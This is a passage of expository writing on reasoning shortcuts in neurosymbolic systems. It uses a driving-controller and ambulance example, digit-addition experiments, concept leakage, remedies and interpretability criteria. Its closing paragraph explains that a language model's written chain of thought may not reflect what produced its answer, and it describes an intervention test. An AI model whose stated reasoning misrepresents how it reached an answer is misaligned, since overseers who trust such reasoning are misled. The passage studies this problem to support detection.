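In MYCIN, the doctor connected the symbols to the patient. For example, a doctor who knew what "compromised host" meant answered the program's question about whether the patient was one. People had also recorded the prior offences that the CORELS list refers to. In the driving controller, a network supplies the facts, so their meaning depends on how engineers trained the network.

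### Twenty-seven ways to be right

Engineers could label every training image with the facts it shows, but this is expensive. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that people can and do train such systems using only labels for the final output. For the controller, each image would then be labeled only "stop" or "go". Gradient descent adjusts the network until the rule, applied to the network's two outputs, gives the right decision. The training procedure uses the rule's logic but not the English meaning of the word "pedestrian".

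The network can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the system makes correct decisions but its symbols carry unintended meanings. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues show how to count the possibilities. Let g be the actual situation on the street, α(g) the facts that the network reports in that situation, and β the rule. A mapping α fits all the labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

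The count assumes that the network reports the same facts for every image of a given situation, and that it is flexible enough to learn any mapping. The controller has four situations and four possible reports, which allow 4⁴ = 256 mappings. The stop-or-go labels rule out most of them:

| Actual situation | Correct decision | Reports that produce it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | 1 |
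| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and the engineers intended only one of them. One of the other 26 swaps the two names, and another reports both facts whenever there is any reason to stop.

Now suppose the engineers also label the red lights. When there is only a red light, the network can report either "red light" or both facts, and it has the same two choices when both facts are true. When there is only a pedestrian, it must report "pedestrian", because it can't report a red light but must still report something that stops the car. The count falls to 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The three remaining shortcuts are wrong only about pedestrians, and only when the light is red. If the engineers label both facts, only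 the intended mapping is left.

These numbers are not probabilities, since training may favour some mappings over others. Collecting more images doesn't reduce them, because they already apply to training data that covers all four situations and contains no wrong labels. Marconato and colleagues prove that even unlimited data can't single out the intended mapping if the rule gives the same output for different sets of facts.

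Training therefore penalises an ordinary mistake but not a shortcut. If a network misses a man at dusk, it causes a wrong decision, and more images taken at dusk may help. Reporting the man as a red light still leads to the right decision, so training does not correct it.

Shortcuts can also mislead investigators who rely on the scores. If the network gives "red light" a score of 1 whenever someone is on the crossing, the car will stop whatever the score for "pedestrian" is, so that score can have any value. It might usually be 0.1 even when the car stops correctly for people. An engineer who found a 0.1 after a crash would naturally take it as evidence that the network failed to detect the person, but the unusual score would be the low one for "red light". She could find this out only by comparing the crash with ordinary stops.

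### The same network in an ambulance

Marconato and colleagues use an ambulance to show how a harmless shortcut can become dangerous. Suppose the network reports every reason to stop as a red light, and the manufacturer reuses it in an autonomous ambulance whose rules allow it to ignore red lights in an emergency but require it to stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance could then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

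| Actual situation | Network's report | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | go | stop |

The car is right in all four situations, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian in both situations with a pedestrian. The network is the same in both cases, and both sets of rules are correct.

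Most of the 27 mappings would cause the ambulance to make at least one wrong decision. It stops for every pedestrian only if the reports in both of the last two rows include "pedestrian". In each of those rows, two of the three possible reports include it, and the report for a lone red light can be any of the three, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 mappings are safe for pedestrians and 15 are not. Of those 12, eight make the ambulance stop needlessly at a lone red light, and the other four make all its decisions correct.

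Marconato and colleagues concede that shortcuts don't matter if people only want accurate decisions that comply with the rules. They don't affect an owner who never reuses the network or asks for an explanation. But a manufacturer that calls the controller transparent is also promising correct explanations, and this car's dashboard would display "stopping for red light" when a child crosses at a green light.

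A proof that the car brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian would be worthless here, because this network never reports one.

### Digits that add up

Researchers often study shortcuts in arithmetic with images of handwritten digits, where the network reads the digits and a rule adds them. In one example from the overview, the training set has two items: a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The network could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so 60 readings fit the labels.

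Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case. The system receives three images, and the only requirement is that the digits it reads in the first two add up to the digit it reads in the third. Nobody supplies the correct total. The network can then read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, and an auditor who checked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong. Labeling a single pair of images with a total of 9 would rule out this solution, though other shortcuts could remain.

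*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes such faults to symmetries in the constraints. In its example, a network has to match four outputs to four digits, and swapping two of the digits still satisfies every addition constraint. The driving rule has the same weakness, because "red light or pedestrian" and "pedestrian or red light" are the same condition. Designers can look for these symmetries before training.

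Shortcuts were common in the experiments from 2023. Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining networks with rules: DeepProbLog, which adds up probabilities as in the controller's second design; the Semantic Loss, which penalises rule-breaking during training; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. With each method, they trained models on examples of every combination of two digits until 30 were nearly perfect. Of these models, 97% had a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 83% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

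In another task, the system had to determine whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. The network received the true bits as input, so it did not have to recognize them from images, but all the models still learned shortcuts.

These problems are small and artificial, and according to the overview, it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that a network will learn the intended meanings just because the rules are correct and the answers are right.

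### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the decisions. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, in which a network predicts named concepts and the model computes its final output from those concepts alone. The driving controller has the same structure, but in a concept bottleneck model the designers label the concepts for training, and a second component usually learns the last step from data instead of following a written rule.

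According to Marra and colleagues, concept labels make the link between a model's variables and their intended meanings explicit, so people can inspect it. The designers have to choose a suitable vocabulary and usually have to pay for the labels, even though many mixed systems were supposed to make such labels unnecessary. Newer "label-free" versions use pretrained language and vision-language models to name what the network has learned. These cost less, but errors in the pretrained models' concepts can carry over into the new model.

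A concept's numerical value can carry information beyond what its label describes. This is called leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2021. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101 bits, or about 6.7.

Suppose a car has a learned last step that decides how hard to brake. The network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.95 for a walking adult and 0.75 for a running child. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct when engineers check the concept. But the drivers in the training data braked harder for running children, so the last step has learned to brake harder at 0.75 than at 0.95. An engineer who reads the record would think the car brakes harder when the network is less certain. The car actually brakes harder because a child is running, but the model has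 no named concept for that.

Leakage can also cause a human correction to make the decision worse. If a safety driver sees the child and raises the score from 0.75 to 1, the score becomes more accurate, but the car will brake more gently because the last step treated the score as a measure of something else.

The designers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before the last step, which leaves at most one bit per concept. But this discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which may be useful when the network is unsure. The controller's written rule allows much less leakage than a learned last step, because a higher score for either fact can only make stopping more likely.

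### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues also tested concept labels on real driving scenes. A system had to choose whether to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right from images described by 21 yes-or-no concepts. They scored both actions and concepts with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most cases of a category and raises few false alarms.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
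|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both kinds of label and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. A manufacturer that chose a system by how well it made driving decisions would therefore have picked one of the two systems with the least reliable symbols. Even with labels, the concept score stayed near 60, so shortcuts can't explain all the errors. Some labels were wrong, especially those needed for left turns.

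CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, did well on both measures. But its last step also uses concepts that nobody has named or labelled, so the named ones don't fully account for its decisions.

Engineers can also add constraints, for example by training the same network on several tasks, so that a meaning has to work in all of them. If they trained the controller's network on the ambulance's decisions as well as the car's, only the four mappings that give the right decisions for both vehicles would remain. Those four always report pedestrians correctly, but when someone is on the crossing, three of them sometimes report a red light that isn't there, miss a real one, or both. In an experiment with digits, systems trained only on addition had concept scores of about 0, those trained only on multiplication scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both tasks together scored between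 98 and 100.

Another constraint requires the network to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, so that different situations produce different reports. In the controller, "neither" must still be reported as "neither", but the other three situations can be matched with the other three reports in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, including the one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian".

A stronger constraint is to make each output depend only on its own fact. In the controller, this would leave only the intended mapping, because a red light alone could change only the "red light" output, and a pedestrian alone could change only the "pedestrian" output. With digits, engineers can come close to this by using the same network to read each image separately. This design eliminated the shortcuts in the experiments on addition and on three bits. The constraint is harder to enforce in the controller,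 where one image shows both facts.

The design also failed when the training data was incomplete. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12, the network could swap even digits for odd ones. The Semantic Loss version scored 99.3 on sums and 0.2 on digits. No single remedy solved the problem for any of the three methods. Combining concept labels, reconstruction and the penalty from the driving test raised the digit score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for the Semantic Loss.

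Later work has explained these results better but hasn't produced a general solution. The 2025 overview concludes that finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling is still an open problem. Marra and colleagues (2026) likewise say that constraints narrow the possible interpretations but don't necessarily leave only one.

They also suggest letting users correct a concept when the model's interpretation differs from theirs. Each correction acts as a new concept label, so enough of them could exclude every shortcut. But people usually investigate a system after it has done something wrong, and a shortcut produces correct decisions. Reviewers who looked only at the car's mistakes might never see a case where it reported a pedestrian as a red light. They would need to check a sample of its successful stops.

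### Which definitions detect the fault

Many definitions of interpretability cover only the step from the network's output to the decision, so they can't reveal whether the network relies on a shortcut. If it does, the rule is still simulatable, its sufficient reasons are the same, and the controller would still be 100% transparent under Wang and Lin's measure. Testing the rule for faithfulness doesn't reveal the shortcut either. "The car stopped because the network classified the light as red" accurately describes the calculation even when the light is green.

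Tests of whether people can predict the car's behaviour may also miss the fault. A passenger who sees someone on the crossing predicts that the car will stop, and it does. A missed pedestrian would prove her prediction wrong, so these tests can reveal that error more easily than a shortcut. To expose the shortcut, an experimenter would have to include scenes with a pedestrian but no red light, and ask her what the dashboard will display.

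Lipton's decomposability gives a less clear answer. If the network outputs "red light" for every reason to stop, that output still has an intuitive meaning, "reason to stop". An engineer who discovered this could rename the output and so describe the system accurately. The renamed system still couldn't run the ambulance, because its outputs don't distinguish pedestrians from lights. If the network had only swapped the two names, she could swap them back and the ambulance would work. So the system fails decomposability only if the criterion requires each part to have the meaning on its label.

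Other definitions do require this. Marra and colleagues' condition that symbols have the same meaning in the network and in the rules excludes shortcuts by definition. Barbiero and colleagues' concept-closure invariance also excludes them, because with a shortcut "red light" would be true of different scenes for the network and for the passenger. An inspector still has to check whether a particular car meets either condition. A few hundred labelled images of pedestrians at green lights would expose this shortcut, which takes far less work than labelling a whole training set to prevent it.

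The backward explanations of Paul and colleagues could provide a clue from a single image, although their method can't yet handle a network of this size. For the child at the green light, the program would first find that "red light" was enough to stop the car, then look for pixels that guaranteed this report. If those pixels showed the child, an engineer would have good reason to doubt the label. The engineer would have to notice the mismatch, because the program doesn't check whether a report's name is accurate.

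The same doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write out before their answers, usually called a "chain of thought". If training rewards only correct answers, it doesn't require the model's calculation to follow the written steps, just as the stop labels didn't require "red light" to mean a red light. A model may therefore write "there is a child on the crossing, so the car must stop" without that step having led to its answer, though readers naturally assume that it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) discusses this problem. A researcher can test a written step by changing it to "the crossing is empty" and letting the model continue. If the answer is still "stop", it probably didn't depend on that sentence. If the answer changes, the sentence had some influence, but the model may also have used information that it never wrote down.
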